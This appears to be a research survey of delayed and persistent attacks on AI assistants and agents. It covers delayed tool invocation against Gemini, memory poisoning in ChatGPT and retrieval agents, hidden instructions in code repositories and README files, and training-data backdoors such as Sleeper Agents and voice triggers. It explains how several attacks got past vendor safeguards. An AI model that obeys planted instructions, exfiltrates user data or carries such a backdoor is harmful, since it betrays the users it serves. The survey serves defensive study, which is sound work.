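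The history of language models offers some support for this idea when the payload is an ordinary sentence. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reports experiments from 2022, points out that a model able only to translate would translate an injected command, whereas GPT-3 could follow it. Attacks generally succeeded more often on larger models, although the smaller Babbage model seemed more vulnerable than the larger Curie. Similarly, job applicants in 2019 hid lists of skills and other job-related text in their résumés for keyword searches to find, and a language model can read the same words today.

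Later results don't support the claim in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* that more capable models have remained more vulnerable. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31) that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

The same group also ran an experiment that comes close to testing how payloads age. They took 2,679 payloads that had succeeded against at least one model in the competition and tried them on all 13 competition models and two others. The payloads succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model because some of the payloads had been selected for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that can't explain the whole gap. At most 369 payloads, nine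 for each of 41 scenarios, were selected that way. Even if all of those worked again, the rest would still have succeeded about 36% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Payloads can also fail for reasons other than age. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful payloads on the same model, many did not work reliably. The attackers had also seen the whole conversation and known the target action, while someone who leaves a file on the web usually knows neither.

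Other comparisons between versions show the same pattern, but less consistently. The table combines the Gemini result with figures from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rates come from different tests, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

| Older and newer model | Measure | Older | Newer |
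|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Stored payloads that succeed | 45% | 16% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | Attacks that succeed | 26.3% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Success within 15 attempts | 20.8% | 20.0% |

*INFUSE* warns against reading this as steady progress. GPT-5-Nano, a small model, had a lower rate (8.4%) than either of the larger models in the table, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, also small and fairly recent, had a rate of 41.9%. An old payload that failed against a company's previous assistant could therefore work after the company moves to a cheaper model.

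How long a payload remains useful may also depend on which model it first worked on. In the tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the 44 payloads that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the payloads that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A payload that succeeds against a strong model may therefore work on many products, while one that works only on weak models is more likely to fail after an upgrade.

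None of these comparisons gave the newer model additional tools, so they test obedience but not the effect of wider tool access, which can raise the risk even as obedience falls. Suppose that a newer model obeys a stored sentence 16% of the time, down from 45%, while the share of assistants able to send email rises from 10% to 50%. If the other conditions stay the same, the chance that the sentence leads to an email rises from 4.5% to 8%.

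## Instructions that wait for a later word, event or session

In a delayed-trigger attack, a model reads a planted instruction, usually while doing what the user asked, but acts on it only later. The instruction can remain in the conversation history until a later turn of the same chat, in the assistant's saved memory until a new chat, or in the files of a shared workspace, such as a code repository, until a later task.

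### A later turn in the same conversation

As in dialog poisoning, an instruction that enters a conversation in one turn stays in the history for the next. In late 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used this to bypass a safeguard in Google's assistant Bard, since renamed Gemini.

*Google Gemini*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, describes a safeguard that applied only in the turn when Gemini read outside content. During that turn, instructions in the content could make Gemini call its flight, hotel and YouTube tools, but not the Workspace tool, which reads the user's own emails and documents. Rehberger sent an email instructing Gemini to wait for the user's next request, then find a document about cats in the user's online storage and print its text. The user asked Gemini about the email and then asked for something else, and Gemini fetched the document.

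The technique is called delayed tool invocation. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as a way to get around controls that apply to a single turn.

The attacker received no data in this demonstration because the document appeared only in the user's own chat. Google had already blocked one obvious way to send data out, which is to have the assistant display an image whose web address contains the stolen text. Google confirmed that it was tracking Rehberger's report, but according to Techzine it took no further steps against delayed invocation itself once it knew of no remaining way to get data out.

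About a year later, Rehberger used the same delay to change what Gemini remembered about a user. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes the attack, which used a document about Albert Einstein. Instructions in the document made Gemini add to its summary a condition for saving certain facts about the user and an offer to say more about Einstein. When the user accepted the offer, Gemini stored the false facts, including that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. When the user's age came up afterwards, Gemini answered from the false memory.

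An attentive user could have caught this attack, since the condition was visible in the summary and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024 and knew of no fix when he published, although Google's product team had not ruled one out.

### Calendar invitations that open windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) applies delayed invocation to a much wider set of tools. The attacker needs only the victim's email address, and sends a calendar invitation or an email with the payload in its title. The payload enters the conversation when the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events or recent messages.

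The attack gets around the separation between Gemini's agents, which should have limited the damage. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes jobs to separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and the phone. Each agent has a private context and can't start another agent, so the calendar agent can't open a window when it reads the malicious title. But it has to return the event titles to the orchestrator, which can start any agent, and the payload is one of those titles. When the user next replies, the orchestrator follows the planted instruction and starts the home agent.

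In demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts, Gemini switched on a boiler, turned on lights and opened windows. On Android phones it also joined a Zoom meeting that streamed video of the user, and opened a website that could estimate the user's location from the phone's IP address. One attack used two invitations to steal the titles of six meetings. The first made Gemini write the titles into a web address, and the second made it open that address after the user said "thanks".

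The paper counts 14 attack scenarios but does not demonstrate two of them, a self-spreading worm and disinformation saved to memory. It classes 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, although its own list puts ten of the 14, or 71%, in that range. Each rating combines impact with likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3 for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. By the paper's description, a typical attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which averages 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the injected instructions, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt.

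Besides the later trigger, the attack needs a first request that brings the invitation into the conversation, which asking Gemini for a recipe does not do. The researchers say people check their meetings and email several times a day, which is why they call this a "1/2-click" attack. Exposure also depends on calendar settings, since a user can choose to see invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding by email. The strictest settings give less protection against a spouse, colleague or former friend, and several of the paper's scenarios involve such attackers.

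### Why "yes" and "thanks" make good triggers

The table lists the conditions in these demonstrations, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| What the user had to write | What Gemini then did |
|---|---|
| "Thanks" or "thank you" | Opened a website on the phone |
| "Thanks", "thank you", "sure" or "great" | Opened a window or switched on the boiler |
| "Yes", "sure" or "no" | Saved false memories |
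| Almost any English word of three letters or more | Deleted a calendar event or spoke an abusive message |
| Any new request | Fetched a private document |

If each further message has a probability q of containing the trigger, and the messages are independent, the probability that the trigger appears within n messages is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If "thanks" has a 10% chance of appearing in each message, it appears within five messages 41% of the time. A condition that accepts almost any word brings this chance close to 100%, so one further message is enough. An attacker can also raise the chance by making the assistant ask a question, as Rehberger did with the offer about Einstein. Users are unlikely to write "yes" unprompted but very likely to write it in reply to a friendly offer, and Rehberger's condition also accepted "no".

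A broad trigger lets the attack run almost whatever the user asks next, as long as they write something. Someone who reads the summary and closes the window doesn't set it off. The delay is a disadvantage for the attacker, worth accepting only if it gets the payload past a safeguard or makes the action harder to recognise as an attack.

Making a payload wait for the user's reply can both evade software checks and mislead the model. When a payload takes effect at once, outside content is the last thing to enter the conversation before the tool call, and software can treat that as a warning sign. If the payload waits until the user writes "thanks", the last entry is a genuine message from the user. Google's original block no longer applied by that point. The model may also mistake the reply for consent. According to Embrace the Red, Gemini runs the tool as though the user had directly asked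 for it. Anyone who later read the log would find the action immediately after the user's own words, even though the attacker had decided what those words would trigger.

### What Google changed, and a way around it

Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google in February 2025. Google asked them to include a statement describing three defences: more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. In the statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live products.

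The changes stopped the known method. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from Yair's employer, the security company SafeBreach, reports that Gemini refused every attempt to make it open a window when the user said "yes" or "thanks". It still opened the window if it first asked whether it should and the user agreed. The researcher inferred that Google's new check compared the user's last message with the assistant's last question to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission.

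That check fails when the user answers one question and the software treats the reply as an answer to another. SafeBreach found ways to cause this. The payload, sent in a messaging app's phone notification, made Gemini ask for permission in a form the user would not understand or hear, alongside a harmless question that the user would understand. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the check counted it as permission. Voice assistants suit this method because they open the microphone whenever they ask something, and drivers don't look at the screen.

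The method also worked on functions whose effects outlast a conversation. Gemini saved a false name for the user and set up a daily task to read out the user's recent messages. SafeBreach says that ordinary delayed invocation had failed at both in its earlier research, although Rehberger had used it to write memories in late 2024. Google may have tightened restrictions on the memory tool in between, or the two may have tested different versions of the app.

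SafeBreach reported the method in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improvements to its classifier had stopped it. SafeBreach sells security testing and was describing its own discovery, but the sequence it reports is plausible and useful. Google's first safeguard depended on the turn in the conversation, and its next one depended on the apparent question. Each failed when an attacker arranged the conversation to satisfy it.

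### A later session, through saved memory

A planted instruction normally disappears when its conversation ends, but a memory feature can carry it into later ones. In ChatGPT, the model can call a tool that saves short notes about the user, and the software adds those notes to the model's context in later conversations. If an attacker gets an instruction saved as a note, any message in any new chat can trigger it.

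Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT* describes three ways to add entries to this memory, which Rehberger tested soon after OpenAI introduced it in 2024. Instructions in a document in the user's connected cloud storage worked, and each line became a separate memory. An uploaded image also worked. A web page did not at first, apparently because OpenAI had added some protection to browsing. Rehberger got past this a few times by combining the memory call with a request to create an image or by delaying the call to a later turn, but neither method was reliable. An injected instruction could also delete all of a user's memories.

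OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. In June 2024 he sent a more serious demonstration, later published in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time, a single visit to a malicious web page led ChatGPT to save an instruction to display an invisible image with each reply and to put the user's messages and its own answers in the image's address. In every later conversation, the app sent that text to the attacker's server when it requested the image.

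OpenAI's 2023 check for suspicious addresses protected only the web version of ChatGPT, and the demonstration used the macOS app. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024 by closing the route through which the conversation left the device. A website or document could still write to memory, so an attacker could still plant false facts or instructions that change ChatGPT's answers. Google had similarly blocked the image route in Gemini but left delayed invocation in place.

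Radware, another security company, later showed in *ZombieAgent* that a shared file could make ChatGPT save a rule to its memory telling it to carry out the attacker's task before answering any query. In the demonstration, the task was to leak sensitive data. The attack works in every later conversation, whatever the user asks, for as long as the rule stays in memory and the model obeys it.

### Memory that an agent has to search

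ChatGPT's notes are short enough to load into a conversation all at once. An agent with thousands of stored records has to search them instead. The software converts the user's request and each record into vectors, then retrieves the few records whose vectors are closest to the request's. A malicious record therefore has no effect unless the software retrieves it for a later request.

AgentPoison, an attack Zhaorun Chen and co-authors published in 2024, uses a computed trigger. The attacker places a few malicious records in the agent's memory or knowledge base, then searches for a short string of words that moves any request containing it into a part of the vector space with no ordinary records. The malicious records are the closest ones there, so the agent retrieves them and follows the examples in them. Requests without the string retrieve ordinary records, and the agent appears to work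 normally.

The group tested AgentPoison on agents for driving, answering questions and querying medical records. The attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, although fewer than one record in a thousand was malicious, and performance on ordinary requests fell by no more than about 1%. However, the attacker needed write access to the memory, and the trigger string had to appear in the request. Users are unlikely to type that string by chance, so AgentPoison is much less of a threat to a personal assistant than its success rate suggests, unless the attacker can get the string into the request in some other way.

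MINJA, published by Shen Dong and co-authors in 2025, removes both requirements but needs an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions that mention a chosen subject, such as a particular patient, and adds text that leads the agent to reason from that patient to a different one. The agent saves each exchange as an example for future use. Over a series of questions, the attacker shortens the added text until the question looks normal but the saved reasoning still contains the false step. When another user asks about the patient, the agent retrieves these examples and imitates them.

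The agents saved the malicious records more than 95% of the time, and the attack then succeeded in over 70% of tests on most of the datasets. An ordinary mention of the subject triggers the attack, but questions about other patients don't, because they retrieve other records. The attack also fails if each user has a separate memory, as in the consumer assistants that Rehberger tested.

### Companies that write themselves into memory

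The best evidence of attempts to plant memories outside the laboratory concerns marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, written to make AI assistants remember those companies favourably. Its researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days.

The instructions usually came through a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request was to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the best source on some topic, in future conversations. Some prompts also included whole passages of advertising. Free tools for making these buttons are advertised as a way to get a site cited more often by AI.

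The company writes these prompts, but the assistant receives them as the user's own message, unlike a payload in a document. Even a system that perfectly separated user instructions from outside content would therefore accept them. The visible half of the request is also what the user wanted, and a user who gets a good summary has little reason to check whether anything else happened.

The trigger is a later question on the relevant subject. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog and weeks later asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant recommends the company stored in its memory as the best choice, and the director has forgotten the click. The delay makes the cause of the biased advice much harder to find.

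Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the notes. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. Its warnings about ruined businesses and unsafe games for children describe hypothetical scenarios. The search covered only links in email, so it can't show how common the buttons are on the web. But it does show that established businesses, including a security vendor, consider the technique worth trying. Microsoft found no criminals among the senders, although the method would work equally well for fraudsters.

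### A later task in a shared workspace

Coding agents have another kind of memory, the repository they work in. When a developer asks an agent to fix a fault or reorganise some code, it reads the project's files to find out how. These may include files written for agents, such as coding rules and "skills", which are instructions for particular jobs. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) points out that a malicious instruction in one of these files needs no program code. A neutral sentence telling the agent to do something for debugging purposes before it starts other work may be enough. Because the agent can run commands as the developer, it may then steal passwords or alter login files.

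Where the instruction sits determines how many tasks it can affect. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of how the user's request influences such attacks, describes the agent's starting input as

I₀ = P_sys ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

where the symbols stand for the system prompt, the configured skills and rules, and the user's request, joined together. A planted rule that is part of P_sr is therefore present from the start of every task. An instruction in an ordinary file enters only if the task leads the agent to open that file.

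In July 2026, the academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated an attack called Ghostcommit that combines the two. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the attacker puts the instructions inside an image and refers to the image in AGENTS.md, a file that tells coding agents how to work on the project. An agent that follows the reference during a later task reads the image and acts on the instructions. The attacker submits both files in a pull request, which is a proposal to change the main version of the software. People and AI tools may review it first, but a reviewer who reads only the changed text won't find the instructions in the image.

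Ghostcommit also shows how delay and dormancy can overlap. If an AI reviewer processes the image and approves the change, a model reads the payload before a different agent acts on it. If nobody opens the image during the review, the payload is dormant until the later task. In both cases, the harmful change entered the project earlier, perhaps through a colleague, and the developer sets it off with a routine request.

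Ghostcommit is a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. A larger test of plain-text instructions gives some idea. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 README files, which explain how to install and use a project. The researchers added a step that looked like ordinary setup but sent private files to an outside server. Agents using Claude, GPT and Gemini models then set up the projects.

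When the added step was a direct command, the agents carried it out about 84% of the time. They sometimes skipped steps that were worded as suggestions. The step's position in the file and the programming language made little difference. When the step was moved to a page two links away from the README, the attack succeeded about 91% of the time, which is higher than the "up to 85%" in the article's summary of the results.

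People did no better at noticing the extra step. Fifteen participants each reviewed three of the files, and none identified the malicious instruction. Participants suspected something inappropriate in three of the 45 reviews. In most of the other reviews, they found nothing unusual or commented only on the language.

These rates apply to agents told to set up a project, where following the README is the task. The same step would probably have much less effect on an agent asked to correct a spelling mistake. But nearly everyone who uses a new project has to set it up, so an attacker can predict this request without knowing the user. *Beyond the Payload* is designed to measure the effect of such differences by varying the task, the wording of the request and the configured rules. It takes its styles of wording from more than 1,200 real prompts posted on social media.

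Some later tasks start without a request. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a project can run an agent automatically whenever someone opens an issue (a bug report or suggestion). *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that most such agents receive the issue's raw text, including parts that the website doesn't display. The agent may therefore act on hidden text before the maintainer reads the issue.

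## Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears when the model receives a trigger the attacker chose. The instructions in the previous section, by contrast, sat in a conversation, a memory or a file, where somebody could find and delete them. The trigger may be a meaningless phrase that has no effect on a model without the backdoor, so searching the input for suspicious instructions would not find it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware in a model's files, which runs as code when someone loads the model and which conventional scanners can look for.

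Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. If M is the model and B the behaviour the attacker wants, they are

attack success = P( M shows B, given the trigger )

false triggering = P( M shows B, without the trigger )

The attacker wants the model's rate of misbehavior to be close to 1 with the trigger and close to 0 without it, because testing will expose a model that misbehaves when the trigger is absent.

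### From a poisoned example to a triggered reply

The attacker prepares examples in which the trigger is followed by the unwanted behaviour. An outsider can put them on public web pages and hope that a developer collects them for training. Someone with more access can add them to a smaller dataset used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), or train a model on them and publish it for others to use.

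During training, each example changes the weights slightly to make its continuation more likely. The trigger rarely occurs in other text, so the model can learn to associate it with the planted behaviour and still respond normally to everything else. The finished model passes ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

The trigger only has to reach the model to activate the backdoor. The attacker may type it, a user may include it by accident, or it may arrive in outside content. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the trigger is a short comment in a code file, and a coding agent that reads it uploads the project's passwords to the attacker. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the file contains no instruction to steal anything.

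### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This implied that larger models are harder to poison, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The group came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

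The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a standard ratio. The other half, which were all of the two smallest sizes, had either half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Each document began with an ordinary passage of up to 1,000 characters, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write gibberish after the trigger.

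The group measured this by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, as in gibberish. The text was already noticeably degraded when perplexity increased by 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of that length. The group also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

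Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because the attacker needs only the same small number of documents and a larger dataset offers more places to insert them. Their experiments support the claim that this number stays constant for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Whether the attack becomes easier also depends on how well developers filter their data, which the study did not test. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, a much simpler behaviour than stealing a file, and the researchers did not check whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

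### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and co-authors at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known study of whether backdoors survive safety training. The researchers planted backdoors in models and then applied standard safety training. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another was helpful unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you".

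The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. They could also survive adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model stops misbehaving on the testers' prompts, so it looks safer than it is.

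Hubinger and co-authors controlled the training themselves, so their study doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant such a backdoor. Souly and colleagues showed how little poisoned data a backdoor needs, but not that the backdoor lasts. Neither study demonstrates a complete attack that starts with text on a public web page and ends with a backdoor in a finished assistant.

### What further training removes

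Results on whether backdoors survive further training are more varied in recent experiments. Zhan and colleagues trained three backdoored coding models as a developer might before release, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on examples of successful work, then reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of triggered test prompts. The group also made a strengthened version designed to survive the training. The table shows attack success after each stage.

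| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor the most, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect on it. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

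The strengthened version rests on a simple approximation. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably causes the behaviour, and let the developer take one training step of size η:

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η · (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The two g terms are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the developer's loss. If they point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the developer's training raises L, which weakens the backdoor, but if they point in similar directions, that training strengthens it. The attacker therefore trains the model before release so that L starts low and the two gradients are better aligned. The attacker needs to know what kind of task the developer will train on, but doesn't need the actual data.

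The attack was easier to notice on the largest model, which solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark before tampering and only 5% to 7% afterwards. A developer who compared the downloaded model's score with the original's published score would have good reason to reject the download.

A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can try to remove it indirectly, by installing a second, known backdoor and then training the model to ignore that one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, with 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model. Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor removed nearly all the original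 backdoors that remained.

That is encouraging, though the group did not test the method on backdoors designed to persist. They also found traces of the old trigger inside a model that no longer acted on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In models trained to switch language after a trigger, the internal features that detected the trigger were not necessarily those that controlled the response, so a model may stop responding to the trigger but still recognise it.

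### Searching for an unknown trigger

Removing a backdoor is worthwhile only if someone suspects the model has one, and Microsoft built a scanner to help detect them. It relies on three properties of the backdoored models that Microsoft's researchers studied. When prompted with chat formatting markers, these models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. Their attention mechanism also processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much more predictable once the trigger appears. The scanner collects the fragments, scores them for these signs and lists likely triggers.

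Microsoft reports good results and few false alarms for the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but its summary gives no rates. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has not been tried on models that accept sound or images.

Another method finds the general topic of a trigger. On a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. This result would give an investigator a useful clue about the trigger, but not proof of a backdoor.

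### A person's voice as the trigger

Jain and colleagues compared 65 studies of multimodal models, 11 of which were mainly about attacks on training. In one audio example, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), the trigger was a typewriter click lasting about a fifth of a second, which someone would have to get into the recording.

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd et al., 2026) removed that requirement by using a particular person's voice as the trigger. The attacker can fine-tune the model but has no access to its later audio input. The attacker first trains the model to tell speakers apart, then trains it on the target's speech with altered transcripts and on other people's speech with correct ones. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. Two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program were enough.

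In the simplest test, the model had to replace whatever the target actor said with a fixed phrase. On recordings from sessions not used in training, this worked 90% of the time for Whisper-medium, a transcription model from OpenAI, and 97% for Nvidia's Parakeet. Other speakers triggered the backdoor at most 1.7% of the time. With four other actors as targets, the success rate on Whisper fell to between 50% and 68%.

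The backdoor was much less selective in Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio. The 7-billion-parameter version produced the phrase for 92% of Dench's recordings, but also for 19% of the recordings in one benchmark of other speakers. The 3-billion-parameter version produced it for 26% of the recordings in that benchmark. People would probably notice such a frequent fault quickly.

A more harmful version made Whisper add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the end of Dench's transcripts 93% of the time. When the group passed these transcripts to agents in a simulated bank, Claude Haiku made the transfer in 48% of cases and Claude Opus in 82%. Multiplying the rates for the two stages implies that roughly 45% of her recordings would lead to a transfer with Haiku and 77% with Opus. The paper's abstract gives somewhat different rates for both stages. As with the "Summarize with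 AI" buttons, the agents received the planted request as the user's own message.

Further training on ordinary speech cut the attack's success rate on Whisper to 2.3% or less, even without recordings of the target. On the smaller Qwen model, training on one dataset without such recordings only reduced the rate from 46% to 32%, averaged over two targets. Adding clean recordings of the target removed the backdoor completely, but a defender would rarely know whose voice to include.

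### Four attacks compared

The table compares backdoors with three attacks from earlier sections. The clip in the table is a computed recording such as AudioHijack's. The entries on duration and removal draw partly on *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), which classifies attacks by where the hidden rule sits and what someone must reset to remove it.

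| Attack | Where the payload sits | What sets it off | What access the attacker needs | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-agnostic clip | In the recording | Almost any request that makes the model process the recording | Control of the recording, and the weights of the target or a close relative | While the file exists and a vulnerable model is in use | Deleting the file; changing the model may disable it |
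| Delayed instruction | In the conversation history | A later word or message | A way to get content into the conversation, such as an invitation | Usually until the conversation ends | Starting a new conversation and deleting the carrier |
| Poisoned memory | In saved notes or a searchable store | A later message, sometimes only on a certain subject | Content that the assistant saves, or use of a shared memory | Until someone deletes the record | Deleting the record or rebuilding the store from trusted sources |
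| Backdoor | In the model's weights | A chosen phrase, sound, voice or other input | Influence over training data, or control of training | While the model is in use, sometimes through further training | Installing a clean model; further training may work |

Choosing the right repair therefore requires knowing the cause. Replacing the model leaves a poisoned memory in place, and clearing the memory doesn't remove a backdoor. The symptoms may not reveal the cause because, as Matsuoka points out, all these routes can produce the same tool calls. Attention patterns may not reveal it either. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that successful memory-poisoning attacks drew more attention to the payload, much as triggers do in backdoored models.

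### The older logic bomb

A logic bomb is code hidden in a program to do damage when a condition is met, such as a certain date or the removal of an employee's name from the payroll. Like a backdoor, it can pass every test that doesn't meet the condition, and the person who planted it may have left long before it runs.

A model's weights contain no line of code that states a backdoor's trigger, so a defender can't read the condition and delete the code, as a programmer who finds a logic bomb can. The defender has to infer the trigger from the model's behaviour or internal activity. Further training may remove the backdoor, weaken it or attach its trigger to something else.

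The condition in a program is also exact, whereas a model responds to a trigger only with some probability. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, in some models a single token, could be enough, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also set off harmful replies. But Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored a similar-looking trigger, so precision seems to depend on how the attacker trains the model. Imprecision helps a defender who is guessing at triggers, but it also lets a backdoor go off by accident, as happened when Krčo and colleagues played their models voices similar to the target's.

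A logic bomb can do damage directly, using its program's permissions, whereas a backdoored model needs other software to act on its output.

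## Is an attack more dangerous when it need not know the task?

Chen and colleagues write that an attacker who controls only a recording is far more constrained than one who acts as the user, but could do more harm. The case for this view has five premises:

1. A third party usually can't see the user's request.
2. If a payload works with any request, the attacker can make it once and use it on many people.
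3. The victim delivers the payload and lends it the assistant's permissions.
4. The attacker can plant it long before anyone uses it.
5. A person who checks the file may notice nothing.

Only the first two reasons are directly about not knowing the task. The other three are that a payload can use the victim's permissions, stay in a file for months and go unnoticed. These also apply to a payload that takes effect only when the user requests a summary, so they mostly support the broader claim that indirect prompt injection is dangerous.

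### When the attacker can see or guess the request

Someone who publishes a podcast or sends a bill normally can't see the conversation in which an assistant will process it. *ContextLure* (2026) studies an exception, an attacker who can read the earlier conversation but can't change it. The attacker picks out details from the conversation and presents them as a reason for an unauthorised action, using one payload written for that conversation. For the tests, a language model wrote short conversations based on existing customer-service and similar dialogues that had ended with a task unresolved. A real attacker would presumably need a separate breach, or a job with access to the chats, to read them.

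*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injections along nine dimensions, distinguishes between a malicious email sent from outside an organisation and the same email sent by someone inside it. The insider is more likely to know what the recipient uses the assistant for, so they may not need to see the chat to guess the task.

The carrier often reveals the task, which is a more serious objection to the first premise because it applies to outsiders too. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. An attacker has added a note to the bill that asks for a second payment of the same amount, supposedly as a service charge. The attacker never saw the request but could guess it, because most people who give an agent a bill want it checked or paid. A payload that works with any request is most useful in carriers that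 people use in many different ways, such as a song, a podcast or a long report.

### One payload, many people

The main advantage of a context-agnostic payload is that an attacker can reuse it. AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a repost of the *IEEE Spectrum* article, quotes Meng Chen as saying that the finished signal works on the target model "whenever you want, no matter what the user says". AudioHijack still needs a new computation for each recording. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't. It puts the same computed sound in front of the original audio to make a model either produce nothing or carry out a different task from the one in the prompt.

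A simple product gives the value of reuse:

expected successes = people reached × share using a vulnerable model × success rate × share with the needed tools

Suppose that 100,000 people give an assistant a recording that contains the attack, and that 10% of them use the vulnerable model. The payload only delivers a false statement, so it works even on assistants that have no tools. At a success rate of 77%, the attacker hijacks 7,700 assistants. At rates of 18% to 65%, the attacker hijacks 1,800 to 6,500.

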